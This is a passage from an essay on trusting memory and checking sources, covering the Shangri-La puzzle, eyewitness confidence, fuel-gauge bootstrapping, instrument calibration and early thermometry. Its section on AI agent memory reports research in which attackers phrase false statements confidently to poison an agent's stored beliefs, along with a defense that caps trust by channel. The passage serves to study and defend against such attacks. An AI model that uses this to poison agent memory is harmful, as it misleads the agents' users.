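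Suppose the coin sends the traveller by the mountains. On the path they can see the mountains, so they are certain of their route. Their memories don't change when they pass through the gate. Arntzenius argues that their credence in the mountain route should nevertheless drop to 1/2, because they would have the same memories whichever way they had come. Conditioning keeps it at 1, because they learn nothing at the gate that they did not expect. Hedden points out that the problem also arises without certainty. Conditioning would keep a traveller who was 99% confident on the path at 99%, so graded confidence in the original observation doesn't solve the problem.

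A graded treatment of the memory itself does better. Suppose the guardians replace a sea memory only with probability q. Before the toss, the chance of going by the mountains and remembering them is 1/2, and the chance of going by the sea and remembering mountains is q/2. So

P(mountains | I seem to remember the mountains) = (1/2) / (1/2 + q/2) = 1 / (1 + q).

This is 0.5 if the guardians always replace the memory, 0.91 if they replace it one time in ten, and 0.99 if one time in a hundred. Arntzenius's answer is the extreme case, in which the memory is worthless as evidence. For smaller values of q, how much the traveller should trust the memory depends on how often such memories are false.

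The calculation starts from the traveller's credences before the toss and adds only the present memory, leaving out everything they saw on the path. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent in this case may, or must, discard earlier evidence in this way.

### Rationality at a single moment

Hedden thinks the traveller should leave out the earlier evidence, because what a person ought to believe depends only on their mental state at that moment. Past credences matter only if they have left a trace in that state. Hedden also holds that a person should treat their own past and future opinions as they would treat anyone else's.

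One argument for this view concerns personal identity. Suppose a machine scans a woman in New York, destroys her body, and builds exact copies of her in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either copy is the same person as the original, but it seems possible to work out what each copy should believe from its apparent memories and new experiences without settling that question. Conditioning relates a person's new credences to that same person's old ones, so it can't be applied to a copy without first settling whether the copy is the original woman.

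Hedden replaces ordinary conditioning with a rule that refers to only one time. The agent takes a fixed prior, which represents how plausible everything is before any evidence, and conditions it on all the evidence they have now. If evidence only accumulates, this rule gives the same results as ordinary conditioning. If the agent loses evidence, the rule leaves it out, so the diner's confidence becomes about 0.1 and the traveller's becomes 1/2.

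The usual betting argument for conditioning counts against this, because a bookmaker who offers bets at two different times can exploit someone who doesn't condition. Hedden compares the earlier and later selves to the two players in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does what they judge best and neither is irrational, though both would have done better if both had refused the bets. The comparison helps only someone who already accepts that a person's earlier and later selves are related like two people, which is the point in dispute.

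The view has another drawback. Hedden imagines Frank, a physicist who changes his favorite interpretation of quantum mechanics several times a day without new evidence. Conditioning forbids this by tying his credences to his earlier ones. Hedden cannot appeal to earlier credences, so he prefers to say that any body of evidence supports exactly one set of credences, which requires a single correct prior. He admits that nobody has found formal principles that identify this prior, and appeals instead to standards such as simplicity and explanatory power. *Time-Slice Epistemology for Bayesians* argues that the most promising attempts to replace rules across time with rules for a single moment fail, though it sketches another such attempt.

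Critics also object that the view permits people to throw evidence away. A researcher could burn the notes of an unwelcome experiment and take a drug to forget it, and their renewed confidence in a favorite theory would then be rational. Hedden can still criticize the decision to take the drug. The researcher can't seem to use a result they no longer have any trace of, so the fault probably lies in that earlier decision.

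### Evidence retained from the past

Weatherson (2015), in *Memory, Belief and Time*, takes the opposite view. Weatherson knows that the Chicago White Sox won baseball's World Series in 2005 but does not remember finding out. On Hedden's account, the evidence for this has to be something present, such as an inclination to believe it. Weatherson holds that the win itself became part of the evidence in 2005 and has remained so, which means nobody has to infer it from how things now seem.

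Weatherson argues that such an inference would usually need a reason to think that memory is reliable, and people could get that reason only by relying on memory. Another argument comes from mathematics, where someone who uses a remembered theorem in a proof does not seem to be reasoning from the premise "I appear to remember this theorem". If they were, most proofs would depend on facts about the mathematician's psychology.

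On this account, a person keeps evidence unless they forget it or get a good reason to distrust their memory. The traveller to Shangri-La has such a reason, because the guardians have announced that a coin toss decides whether the memory will be genuine. A friend who watched the whole journey through a camera in the traveller's glasses has no reason to distrust their own memory and can remain certain of the route.

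In Weatherson's next version of the story, an attendant offers Sati Vegemite or Marmite just before she sets out. She chooses Vegemite, which she has always preferred, so she goes by the mountains and keeps her memories. The guardians dislike people who choose Marmite, and toss a coin for them. Joe chooses Marmite and loses the toss. He goes by the sea, and the guardians give him false memories of the mountains, of choosing Vegemite and of always having preferred it. Both arrive with the same apparent memories, and an attendant tells Sati about the scheme. Weatherson holds that she still knows which way she came, but that Joe should not be confident that he came by the mountains.

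The graded calculation gives a different answer. Suppose half of all travellers choose Marmite and half of those go by the sea. For every two people who arrive with genuine memories like Sati's, one arrives with false ones, so her credence that her memories are genuine should be 2/3. Weatherson would reject this starting point because probabilities depend on a person's evidence. Sati's evidence includes the fact that she likes Vegemite, which means the guardians never altered her memory.

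That reply is consistent, but Joe would give the same one with equal conviction. Weatherson's account may correctly describe what Sati knows, but neither Sati nor Joe could use it to tell whether their own memories are genuine. Anyone deciding how much to risk on such a memory needs the 2/3 figure.

Forgetting the evidence for a belief also makes the belief harder to correct. Weatherson retells a case by Gilbert Harman in which Karen draws a reasonable conclusion from misleading evidence and then forgets what the evidence was. She later learns something that would have shown her the evidence was misleading, but she can't connect the two, so she keeps the belief. Harman thinks this is rational, because nobody can keep track of the sources of all their beliefs. In the earlier jellybean example, an observer who remembers only that the bean was red, and not which room they saw it in, likewise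 has no reason to reconsider when they hear about a red lamp.

### Designing a robot for the trip

In the talk *I'm certain that I went by the Mountains*, Schwarz defends the traveller who stays certain. He compares two robots that collect tennis balls and put them in baskets. One keeps the recorded position of a basket until it detects something that contradicts the record. The other erases its records at every instant and keeps only what its sensors currently detect, so it loses track of the basket whenever it turns around. The first robot is better at the job. Schwarz concludes that a rational agent may hold a belief that their present evidence does not support, if they once had good evidence for it and have received no relevant evidence since.

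A reader of the talk asked why the stored position does not count as present evidence, and Hedden could treat the robot's register as part of its present state. The tennis robots show that keeping records is useful, which Hedden can accept, but not what to do with a record that somebody may have altered.

Schwarz returns to the case in the later *Shangri La Variations* and asks which credence someone should plan to have after the gate if they want it to be as accurate as possible. If they are already on the mountain path, they should plan to stay certain that they came by the mountains, because they know this will be correct. But if they plan before the toss, and passing through the gate will erase any record of the path, they will end up with the same credence whichever way they came, so they should plan for 1/2.

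A common measure of inaccuracy is the squared difference between a credence and the claim's truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Planning to be certain of the mountain route gives an error of 0 after the mountains and 1 after the sea, an average of 0.5. Planning to have a credence of 1/2 gives an error of 0.25 either way. If the guardians replace sea memories only with probability q, the plan with the smallest average error is to have a credence of 1/(1 + q) in the mountain route when one seems to remember it.

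| Chance that the guardians replace a sea memory | Best credence in the mountains | Average error at that credence | Average error if certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.045 | 0.050 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.00495 | 0.00500 |

Binary trust is therefore only slightly less accurate than graded confidence when false memories are rare, but much less accurate when they are common. The agent needs at least a rough idea of q to know which case applies.

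Schwarz applies the same reasoning to a robot whose designers build it before the toss. In one sense the best design depends on the toss's outcome, since a robot that is certain of the right path is more accurate than one that is unsure. But the designers don't know how the coin will land, so they should make the robot unsure. Schwarz suggests judging rationality from a similar position, using a prior that contains no particular facts about the world. An ideal agent would then keep its knowledge of the path, while a merely rational one would lose it.

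Oddly, this means that a traveller on the mountain path who wants to be accurate should plan to become irrational at the gate. But it also explains why both answers to the original case are attractive, since certainty is the better plan for this trip and 1/2 is the better policy for travellers in general. An agent who has to rely on a memory without knowing whether it is genuine can only follow a policy, which favors Arntzenius's answer.

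### What can remove a certainty

The mathematics Rescorla uses to remove certainties let John recover from misreading his test result. It also applies when the first piece of evidence was true. For example, a rabid dog bites Pierre in nineteenth-century Paris. He knows that rabies is always fatal and gives no credence to there being a vaccine, so he becomes certain that he will soon die. A week later he receives Louis Pasteur's new vaccine. His credence in an early death falls from 1 to 1/2, because he already had a conditional credence for what would happen if there were a vaccine.

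In Rescorla's framework, only learning something that had credence 0 can remove a certainty, and John and Pierre both learn something of this kind. The traveller to Shangri-La was certain that they would remember the mountains, and learning something that already had credence 1 changes nothing. The diner who forgets the spaghetti learns nothing. So the method cannot help with the traveller or the diner.

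Rescorla acknowledges a related gap. Suppose a scientist becomes certain of a measurement and then learns that the assistant who reported it is a pathological liar. If the reported value happens to be correct, the framework cannot make her less certain of it.

Brian Skyrms suggested in 1983 that an agent could keep a record of their original probabilities and a list of everything learned since. To withdraw a piece of evidence, they would delete it from the list and recalculate. This method gives the diner and the traveller the credences that Hedden recommends. Rescorla objects that the method does not model what leads an agent to delete an item, which is the hard part when a memory is doubtful rather than gone.

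Rescorla also rejects Williamson's claim that someone who puts one red ball and one black ball in a bag, and then sees ten thousand red draws, can come to doubt that they put the black one in. Rescorla replies that if they really are certain they put it in, they should stay certain, and conclude at most that the ball has since got out.

Neither has to be right if the person was never certain of the memory. Suppose the person starts with a one-in-a-million credence that they misremember and both balls are red. Each red draw doubles the odds of that mistake, since a bag with one ball of each color gives red only half the time. After 20 red draws, the odds are about even, and after 30 they are about 1,000 to 1 that the memory is false. The person needs no special rule for removing certainties, because they gave the mistake a little credence from the start.

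### How accurate confident witnesses are

The guardians announce how often they replace memories, but we aren't told how often ordinary memories are false. Psychologists have tried to measure this for eyewitnesses, who identify a suspect and say how sure they are. Courts have good reason to be wary of that confidence, because in some wrongful convictions, witnesses who had been unsure at the police lineup had become certain by the trial.

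Wixted and Wells (2017), in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, argued that the first statement of confidence is much more informative. They reanalyzed earlier experiments and found that, under good conditions, identifications made with high confidence were usually 95% to 100% correct, while those made with low confidence were much less reliable. Forensic Resources, a website on forensic evidence, lists five conditions that they set:

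- The lineup contains only one suspect.
- The suspect does not stand out.
- The police warn the witness that the offender may not be present.
- The officer who runs the lineup does not know who the suspect is.
- The police record the witness's confidence at the time of the identification.

Without these conditions, even a very confident identification may be wrong much more often.

The 95% also needs careful reading, because the newer method of analysis leaves out witnesses who choose a filler, a person in the lineup whom the police know to be innocent. *Using live-action 360-degree video to assess the impact of exposure duration* (2025) explains that the method does this because courts want to know whether an identified suspect is guilty. If 86 of 100 confident witnesses choose the culprit, 4 choose an innocent suspect and 10 choose a filler, the method gives an accuracy of 86 out of 90,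 or about 96%, although only 86% of the witnesses were right.

The accuracy of a confident identification also depends on how often the suspect is guilty. If an experiment puts the culprit in half of its lineups and 95% of confident identifications of a suspect are correct, such an identification multiplies the odds of guilt by 19. If police lineups included the culprit only one time in five, the same identification would make guilt about 83% probable.

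Critics asked what anyone can conclude in the many real cases where the police do not meet the five conditions, and some thought researchers were stating the new findings with too much certainty. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Eyewitness Confidence Can Predict Accuracy of Identifications, Researchers Find*, the psychologists Mickes, Clark and Gronlund replied that confidence can indicate accuracy even under worse conditions. A jury might therefore learn more from the witness's confidence than from the quality of the lineup. This is compatible with the warning about poor procedures, because confident witnesses can be more accurate than hesitant ones and still be right much less than 95% of the time.

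A witness may also have seen the culprit only briefly or from far away. *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field* (2025) compares a laboratory study with estimates from real police lineups, and concludes that poor viewing conditions lower the accuracy of confident witnesses only a little. They reduce the number of confident identifications much more. Witnesses seem to allow for a bad view by expressing less confidence, though not perfectly. Well-calibrated confidence, which matches how often a person is right, requires this adjustment. The conclusion applies to a first test with a good lineup, before anything else has influenced the witness's memory.

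The police sometimes skip the lineup and show the witness a single person, which is called a showup. *Predicting accuracy in eyewitness showups* (2026) examines records from two US law enforcement agencies. Nobody knew for certain which suspects were guilty, so the researchers checked whether there was strong evidence against them besides the identification. More confident identifications generally went with stronger evidence. But identifications made with the highest confidence were no better supported by other evidence than those where the witness said it was "probably the person".

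The plateau suggests that in such cases a witness's "certain" may mean little more than "probably". But the measure of guilt is imperfect. Investigators may look harder for other evidence after a confident identification, which would make confidence look more accurate than it is.

These results support giving a witness's first statement a graded weight that depends on how the police obtained it, but not giving the same weight to the witness's confidence at a trial months later, because that confidence may reflect what the witness has heard since.

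### Stored memories in AI agents

AI agents that work over many sessions often store facts from earlier ones, and these facts can be outdated or false. One simple policy is to keep only the newest value of each fact, which is a form of binary trust. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, compared this policy with a graded memory that holds a probability for each possible value and updates it by Bayes' theorem.

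On a standard test of questions about long conversations, the graded memory had no advantage, because most of the facts were stated only once or simply changed. Singh then wrote 60 scenarios in which statements about a fact conflicted or went out of date. A language model judged how reliable each statement was from its wording, giving "definitely" more weight than "I think". In four of the five types of scenario, the confident statements were generally the true ones. In the fifth, Singh made the true statements hesitant and the false ones confident.

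| Method | Correct when confidence tracked truth | Correct when confidence was reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Graded memory, weighted by stated confidence | 100% | 0% |
| Keep the newest value | 67% | 42% |
| Language model that reads every statement | 90% | 17% |

On these scores, weighting by confidence beats keeping the newest value unless confidence is reversed in more than about 44% of cases. But Singh built the link between confidence and truth into the scenarios, so they don't show how often it holds in real conversations. The eyewitness studies suggest that the link can be strong for honest people under good conditions.

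An attacker can make false statements sound confident. When Singh worded them as confirmed facts, the model rated their reliability at 0.96 on average. Singh's defense caps the trust in each statement according to the channel it came through, however confident it sounds. With trust in web pages capped at 0.2, as many as 50 false statements could not overturn a fact that four trusted statements supported.

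The cap works partly because of how Singh's formula treats low reliabilities. If a fact has two possible values, a statement with reliability 0.2 multiplies the odds of what it asserts by 0.2/0.8, or 1/4, so it counts as evidence against its own content. An uninformative source should have a reliability of 0.5, which leaves the odds unchanged. This treatment of low reliabilities also makes it harder for true corrections to change the memory. When true corrections came through a channel capped at 0.3, accuracy fell from 100% to 54%. The defense also fails if an attacker can pass a false statement through a trusted tool, unless the system tracks the statement's original source.

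Whether an agent should act on a memory depends on how much harm a mistake would do, as well as on how reliable the memory is. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that stored a delivery address sixty days ago. The agent might reasonably send routine documents there without checking, but it should confirm the address before shipping something valuable, because a mistake would do more harm.

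Suppose there is a 10% chance the address is out of date. A check costs $1 and is right 95% of the time, and declining to ship costs $20. The table shows the expected cost of each choice, assuming the agent acts sensibly on the result of a check.

| Loss if the address is wrong | Ship without checking | Check first | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $2 | $3 | $20 |
| $500 | $50 | $6.30 | $20 |
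| $5,000 | $500 | $21 | $20 |

For the $20 loss, the agent should ship regardless of the check's result, so the $1 check is a waste. For the $5,000 loss, the agent should decline even if the check confirms the address, because the address would still have a 0.6% chance of being wrong. A check is worth paying for only for intermediate losses, here $40 to $3,240, where its result can change the decision.

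Wang and colleagues built a system that makes this kind of calculation for each action. When they changed only the size of the possible loss, it checked memories in none of the low-loss cases, 15.8% of the medium ones and 62.8% of the high ones. In one simulated environment, it spent 33.9% less on checks than a version that did not use earlier results to choose each check, and neither version approved a harmful action because of a bad memory. When they transferred only part of the system to a second environment, 7.9% of the test cases still ended in a harmful action that it had approved.

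The system can check only the assumptions it has identified. If an action depends on a remembered fact that the system hasn't identified as an assumption, it won't check that fact, however large the possible loss.

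## Checking the checkers

An agent that checks a stored address against a customer record relies on the record, which may also be out of date. If the record needs checking too, the agent must eventually either rely on something unchecked or use a source to check that same source. Much of the recent argument about whether a source can be used to check itself concerns Roxanne, a driver the philosopher Jonathan Vogel invented in 2000.

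### Roxanne's fuel gauge

Roxanne's car has a reliable fuel gauge, but she has no reason to think it is reliable. She cannot see into the tank and doesn't remember when she last filled it. In the version that Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, discusses, she reasons like this on the first day:

1. The gauge reads "full".
2. The tank is full.
3. So the gauge is right today.

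She repeats this for nine more days, whatever the gauge reads, and then concludes:

4. The gauge has been right ten times out of ten.
5. So the gauge is reliable.

Philosophers call this bootstrapping, and nearly all of them agree that Roxanne has learned nothing about her gauge. The mistake is harder to find, because she can see the dial, step 3 follows logically from the first two, and step 5 is ordinary induction. Step 2 is also justified under reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, because the gauge is in fact reliable. Vogel therefore presented the case as an objection to reliabilism.

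Weisberg blames the final inference. Beddor (2026) explains in *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian* that Weisberg proposed a rule called No Feedback, which says that intermediate conclusions drawn from some premises cannot make a further claim more probable than the premises alone would make it. Roxanne's premises are ten readings, which alone give no support to "the gauge is reliable", so the rule blocks her inference. *Proper bootstrapping* (2013) objects that Weisberg's rule rejects too much good reasoning and that milder restrictions would also stop Roxanne.

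Induction can't be the whole problem, because the same trick works without it. In *Tell Me You Love Me*, Titelbaum supposes that Roxanne knows the gauge is either always right or always wrong. If she may believe a single reading, she can deduce that the gauge is always right.

Barnett argues that the later steps are hard to reject once Roxanne is permitted to believe the readings. A gauge that picked one of five levels at random would be right ten times in a row about once in ten million attempts, so someone who justifiably believes that the gauge has made no errors can hardly remain unsure whether it is reliable. Small risks of error also accumulate too slowly to justify rejecting the later steps, since a gauge that is right 99.9% of the time has a 99% chance of giving ten correct readings. Barnett concludes that the mistake is in step 2, and that Roxanne should not believe the gauge unless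 she already has some reason to think it is reliable.

The laws of probability support this diagnosis. If the gauge actually matched the tank on ten days, that would favor a perfect gauge over a random one by about ten million to one. But Roxanne observes only that she judges them to match. Because she takes the fuel level from the gauge, she would be certain to make this judgment every day whether or not the gauge worked. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so her confidence in the gauge should not change.

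Beddor reaches the same result from conditioning. Roxanne's evidence is the readings, so her new credence that the gauge is reliable should equal her old credence given those readings. Her beliefs about the tank cannot add to that evidence, so No Feedback follows from the standard rule and needs no separate defense.

A gauge's readings can sometimes be evidence that it is faulty, even without an independent check. If the needle climbed from a quarter to three quarters when nobody had bought fuel, Roxanne should suspect a fault. Titelbaum excludes such clues by having her brother drive the car and partly refill it between readings, so that no sequence of readings would look odd.

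### Small roundings and investigations that cannot fail

Someone with good reason to trust an instrument can still make Roxanne's mistake by trusting it slightly too much. In a case Barnett adapts from Weisberg, Charles has a barometer that shows only "high" or "low". He knows it is right either 95% or 100% of the time and thinks the two are equally likely. He should therefore have a credence of 97.5% in each reading, which Barnett calls the barometer's expected reliability.

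Charles instead treats each reading as certain. After a hundred days he counts a hundred correct readings. A 95% accurate barometer would do that only 0.6% of the time, so he becomes more than 99% confident that his barometer is perfect. If he had kept his credence in each reading at 97.5%, he would rightly have learned nothing about the barometer's accuracy, and would still think it equally likely that about 95 readings were correct or that all of them were.

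Rounding 97.5% up to certainty does serious harm here, because Charles uses the rounded readings to estimate the error rate that the rounding ignores. The rounding would matter little if he were only deciding whether to take an umbrella.

Titelbaum describes bootstrapping as a "no-lose investigation". Roxanne can know in advance that her procedure might support the gauge and will never count against it. Titelbaum compares her to a king who wants to know whether a jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to describe his conquests truthfully if he has any, and to invent convincing ones if he doesn't. After an evening of stories, the king knows no more than before, even if every story was true.

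The martingale principle gives the same verdict for degrees of belief, because it rules out a credence that might rise and cannot fall.

### Sources with no outside check

Roxanne could buy a dipstick, but some sources allow no comparable check. In *Epistemic Circularity*, Alston (1986) considers how someone might show that sense perception is reliable. One could collect a track record of perceptual beliefs, such as the belief that there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, but finding out whether that belief is true requires looking. A camera does not help, because someone has to look at the photograph, or at the output of any instrument that reads it.

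Less direct arguments have the same problem. Perception seems to support successful predictions, but people check those predictions by observing the results. Different observers usually agree, but people learn this by listening to them.

Alston calls this epistemic circularity. The conclusion "perception is reliable" doesn't appear among the premises, but anyone who accepts the premises already relies on it in practice. Alston thinks memory, introspection and reasoning probably have the same problem. Steup (2013) argues in *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* that memory does, and adds that if such circularity is always vicious, nobody can give a good argument even that their car is reliable.

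Alston nevertheless thinks a circular argument can justify its conclusion. Suppose that seeing a goldfinch justifies someone in believing it is there, even if they haven't first proved that their eyes work. They can then justifiably accept many such observations and infer from them that perception is reliable. The argument cannot persuade someone who truly doubts perception, because that person would reject the premises.

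The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* quotes a later book in which Alston admits that this achieves little. A crystal-ball gazer could also claim that if crystal balls are reliable, their track record shows it, so the argument doesn't distinguish sources that deserve trust from those that don't.

### Easy knowledge or none

Stewart Cohen frames the problem as a dilemma about whether a person must know that a source is reliable before they can gain knowledge from it.

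If people can have justified beliefs without first having reason to trust their source, knowledge of reliability becomes too easy. *Does Suppositional Reasoning Solve the Bootstrapping Problem?* illustrates this with a pack of colored cards. A person going through the pack notes that the first card looks red and is red, that the next is also the color it looks, and so on. They conclude that their color vision is reliable, although they never tested it. Cohen points out that this problem affects every theory that allows such beliefs, not only reliabilism.

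If people must know that a source is reliable before they can gain knowledge from it, they may be unable to gain knowledge from any source. To learn that a source is reliable, they need to know that some of its reports are true, and they can only check this with the same source or another they have already verified. They have a limited number of sources, so they eventually have to return to one they have already used, whereas the chains that Lewis and Reichenbach discussed are endless. The ancient sceptics pointed out the same circle, which philosophers now call the problem of the criterion.

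Ernest Sosa replies by distinguishing two kinds of knowledge. Animal knowledge requires only a true belief from a reliable source. Reflective knowledge also requires a coherent view of one's own sources that explains why they are reliable. People first gather animal knowledge through perception, then use it to learn that perception is reliable, which turns their earlier knowledge into reflective knowledge. Cohen and James Van Cleve object that this is still Roxanne's reasoning, and that Sosa has renamed its stages without making it any harder to complete.

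*Easy Knowledge, Circularity, and the Puzzle of Reliability Knowledge* (2019), also by Steup, denies that either perceptual knowledge or knowledge that perception is reliable comes first. At any given time, a person has one only if they also have the other. Steup compares this to mutual support and argues that it looks vicious only if one kind of knowledge has to exist before the other.

This may describe the structure of what people know, but a driver who trusts a broken gauge could have beliefs with the same structure. Steup's earlier article has a more useful test. Using a crystal ball to confirm its own reliability is foolish, and believing that a witness is reliable only because they claim to be is dogmatic. But a witness's extensive testimony can reveal their reliability if the listener examines it critically. The difference seems to be that long testimony gives an unreliable witness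 many chances to contradict themselves.

Crispin Wright, by contrast, replies that people are entitled by default to trust their basic sources, without first having evidence for that trust. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that his defense seems to show that this trust is practical, since people could not investigate anything without it, but not that it is likely to be correct. Beddor answers that starting credences are justified if they are in fact accurate enough across situations like the person's own. This lets most people trust their senses, but they cannot confirm by reflection alone that their credences meet the condition.

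### Asking a source about itself

Barnett separates bootstrapping from the simpler procedure of asking a source whether it is reliable. Carol visits an island where knights always answer correctly and fools answer at random. She asks one islander, A, about another, B. Each is equally likely to be a knight or a fool. If A says B is a knight, Carol's credence that B is a knight should rise from 1/2 to 3/4.

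If A says that he himself is a knight, her credence in that should rise only to 2/3. A fool who is wrong about someone else sometimes calls a fool a knight and sometimes calls a knight a fool, but a fool who is wrong about himself always claims to be a knight, so the claim is weaker evidence. It is still some evidence, because a fool might have answered "no". Roxanne's procedure could not have given a "no", so its result is not evidence.

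The method fails against systematic error. Suppose A might also be a knave, who always answers wrongly, and that all three types are equally likely. A knave would also claim to be a knight, so the claim raises the probabilities of a knight and a knave from 1/3 to 2/5 each and lowers that of a fool to 1/5. A's expected reliability stays at one half. Descartes worried about this kind of deceiver, and Barnett concludes that asking our faculties about themselves does not resolve that worry.

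Barnett suggests instead that a person's own faculties differ from outside sources such as gauges and islanders. People need a reason to trust a gauge before they believe it, but perhaps they can rely on their own reasoning without one. If so, using reasoning to check reasoning is not objectionable in the way Roxanne's procedure is. Barnett only sketches this proposal and does not explain why a source should be trusted more because it is inside a person.

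Graded confidence makes the dilemma less severe, because an agent can start with partial trust and let checks change it. Suppose Roxanne buys a dipstick and gives the dipstick and the gauge each a 50% chance of being reliable. An unreliable instrument shows one of five levels at random. The chance that both are reliable starts at 25%. It rises to 63% after they agree once, 89% after twice and 98% after three times, because two independent instruments would agree only one time in five if either were unreliable.

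Roxanne did not have to know beforehand that either instrument was reliable, and the two could have disagreed on either day. She still accepts without checking her starting credences, her eyesight, and the assumption that no common fault makes the instruments agree.

### Calibration against something better

Instrument calibration usually starts from a better position, because one instrument deserves more trust than the other. Bovens and Hartmann give the example of a doubtful method for dating ancient artifacts. Archaeologists can try it on artifacts that have reliable dates chiseled into them. If it gives the right dates, they have more reason to trust it on artifacts without such dates.

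Their model applies to the mercury meter from the lake. Suppose the meter has a 50% chance of being reliable and, if broken, gives a positive report at random half the time. The scientist tests it on two samples that certainly contain mercury. If both reports are positive, trust in the meter rises to 80%, because a broken meter would give two positives only a quarter of the time. In the earlier example, a positive report on the fish raised the credence in a factory leak from 0.5 to 0.625. After this calibration, the same report raises it to 0.7.

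Scientists often have no samples whose contents they know for certain, so they may have to check the meter against a better one, which might be broken too. The table assumes that each better meter has an 80% chance of being reliable and that every report is positive.

| Two samples used for the check | Trust in the meter afterwards |
|---|---|
| Certain to contain mercury | 80% |
| Each 50% likely to contain it, compared with one better meter | 77% |
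| Each 50% likely to contain it, compared with a different better meter for each | 76% |
| Each 10% likely to contain it, compared with one better meter | 37% |

In the last row, the two meters agree perfectly, but trust in the first one falls. Mercury was so unlikely in these samples that a series of positive reports probably means both meters are broken. Calibration therefore works best on samples whose contents the scientist can already predict.

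The second and third rows show that, for ordinary values, one calibrating instrument is slightly better than two, although independent instruments are usually better for testing the hypothesis itself. This result surprised Bovens and Hartmann. It occurs because two plausible reports from the same calibrator increase trust in it, and so in the meter that agrees with it.

The random errors in this model also make calibration look easier than it is. A meter stuck on "positive" would pass every test on samples that contain mercury, so the scientist should include a clean sample, which would expose the fault at once.

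Anyone who relies on a calibration trusts that the meter will behave on the lake's fish as it did on the test samples, and that nothing has changed since the calibration. The OPERA group calibrated its timing system properly, but a badly connected cable later made the calibration wrong.

### The top of the chain

The instrument used for a calibration needs calibrating too. In metrology, the science of measurement, these checks form chains. A shop checks its scale with a set of weights, a laboratory checks those weights against better ones, and a national institute checks the laboratory's weights. Metrologists call a result traceable if a documented series of such comparisons connects it to an agreed reference, with an uncertainty stated at each step.

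If a comparison has an uncertainty of 4 milligrams and the standard has an uncertainty of 1 milligram, the combined uncertainty is √(16 + 1), or about 4.1 milligrams. The standard adds only 3%, so each link needs to be only a few times better than the one below it.

Until 2019, every calibration chain for mass ended at a platinum-iridium cylinder kept near Paris, whose mass was one kilogram by definition. When metrologists compared it with its official copies around 1990, the copies had gained about 50 micrograms on average, relative to the cylinder, in roughly a century. The metrologists could not tell whether the copies had become heavier or the cylinder lighter. Measuring the cylinder against itself would have been as useless as Roxanne's procedure, because the result would always have been one kilogram.

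The current definition of the kilogram fixes the value of the Planck constant, a basic quantity in quantum physics. Laboratories can now produce a kilogram in different ways, such as using a Kibble balance, which compares an object's weight with an electromagnetic force, or calculating the number of atoms in a nearly perfect silicon sphere. In the first comparison under the new definition, the results differed by more than the stated uncertainties could easily explain. Metrologists used an agreed average while they looked for the causes.

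That disagreement was awkward but also an advantage of the new system, because it showed that something was wrong. Metrologists still have to assume that the Planck constant doesn't change and that the physics behind both methods is correct.

### The experimenter's regress

In new areas of research, scientists may have no better instrument to check theirs against. The sociologist Harry Collins described the consequence in *Changing Order* (1985), using the example of the early search for gravitational waves, which are ripples in space predicted by Einstein's theory of gravity.

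In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber announced that he had detected gravitational waves with large aluminum cylinders. Other groups built detectors and found nothing. To decide which detectors were good, physicists needed to know whether there were waves strong enough to detect. But to find that out, they needed a good detector. The sociologist Harry Collins called this circle the experimenter's regress. He contrasted it with the building of a powerful type of laser, where everyone agrees on what counts as success because a working laser can vaporize concrete.

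Weber's critics tried to break the circle by calibrating the detectors. They sent pulses of known energy into the cylinders and found that their own method of analysis detected the pulses much better than Weber's did. Weber accepted this result but replied that real waves might have a different form from the pulses. Collins concluded that any calibration depends on the assumption that the test signal resembles the real one. In his view, physicists settled the matter through persuasion and judgments about each other's competence, because no experiment could force them to agree.

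The philosopher and historian of physics Allan Franklin answered in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (1994) that Weber's critics had good evidence. Several groups had failed to find gravitational waves with different detectors. The critics had also analyzed their own data with Weber's preferred method, which should have revealed the kind of waves he had in mind, and found none.

Weber had also reported that his detector and another group's recorded signals at the same moments. He turned out to have misread the time zones. The recordings he matched were four hours apart, so his procedure had produced a match where there could be none. Like Roxanne's, it seemed able to produce a favorable result whether or not there was anything to find.

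Franklin's account is more convincing in this case, because the critics' checks could have supported Weber and did not. Collins is right that no rule told physicists how much weight to give each check, and that Weber could answer any one of them. But his answers were less plausible together than separately. Physicists who rejected his claim still had to trust that real waves would not differ from the test pulses in some way that caused both methods of analysis to miss them.

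### Thermometers without a thermometer

The first people to build thermometers faced a purer form of the regress because they had nothing to calibrate against. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher and historian Hasok Chang explains how they improved their instruments anyway.

People first judged temperature by touch. Early devices, which Chang calls thermoscopes, had a fluid that rose and fell with heat but no meaningful numbers. People accepted them because they agreed with touch in clear cases, such as hot and cold water. The devices then showed that touch is sometimes wrong. If someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in lukewarm water, the water feels cold to the first hand and warm to the second, but a thermoscope shows a single level.

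Thermoscopes also let investigators look for fixed points, temperatures at which the fluid always returned to the same level. The temperature of boiling water was less steady than they had hoped. In the eighteenth century, Jean-André Deluc removed the dissolved air from water and found that it could reach about 112°C before it boiled. The steam above boiling water had a steadier temperature, so investigators used that to mark the upper fixed point.

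They then had to divide the scale between the fixed points. Mercury, alcohol and air thermometers that matched at both fixed points could still give different readings in between, because the fluids expand differently. An investigator would have needed a thermometer that was already correct to find out which fluid expanded evenly with temperature.

In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault tested thermometers by checking whether those of the same type agreed with each other. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass differed by several degrees at high temperatures. Air thermometers agreed closely even when he changed the density of the air inside. He therefore preferred air thermometers, without assuming that air expanded evenly.

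Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. Investigators adopt an imperfect standard, use it to build a better one, and use that one to correct the first. This is circular in a sense, but at each stage the new instrument could have failed, as the mercury thermometers did.

Regnault had to assume that a body has only one temperature at a given place and time. Without that assumption, two conflicting thermometers could both be right. His test ruled out inconsistent instruments, but it could not detect an error that all air thermometers shared. Physicists could address whether the consistent instruments were correct only later, when they had a theory of heat that defined temperature independently of any particular fluid.

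### A compiler that hides its own tampering

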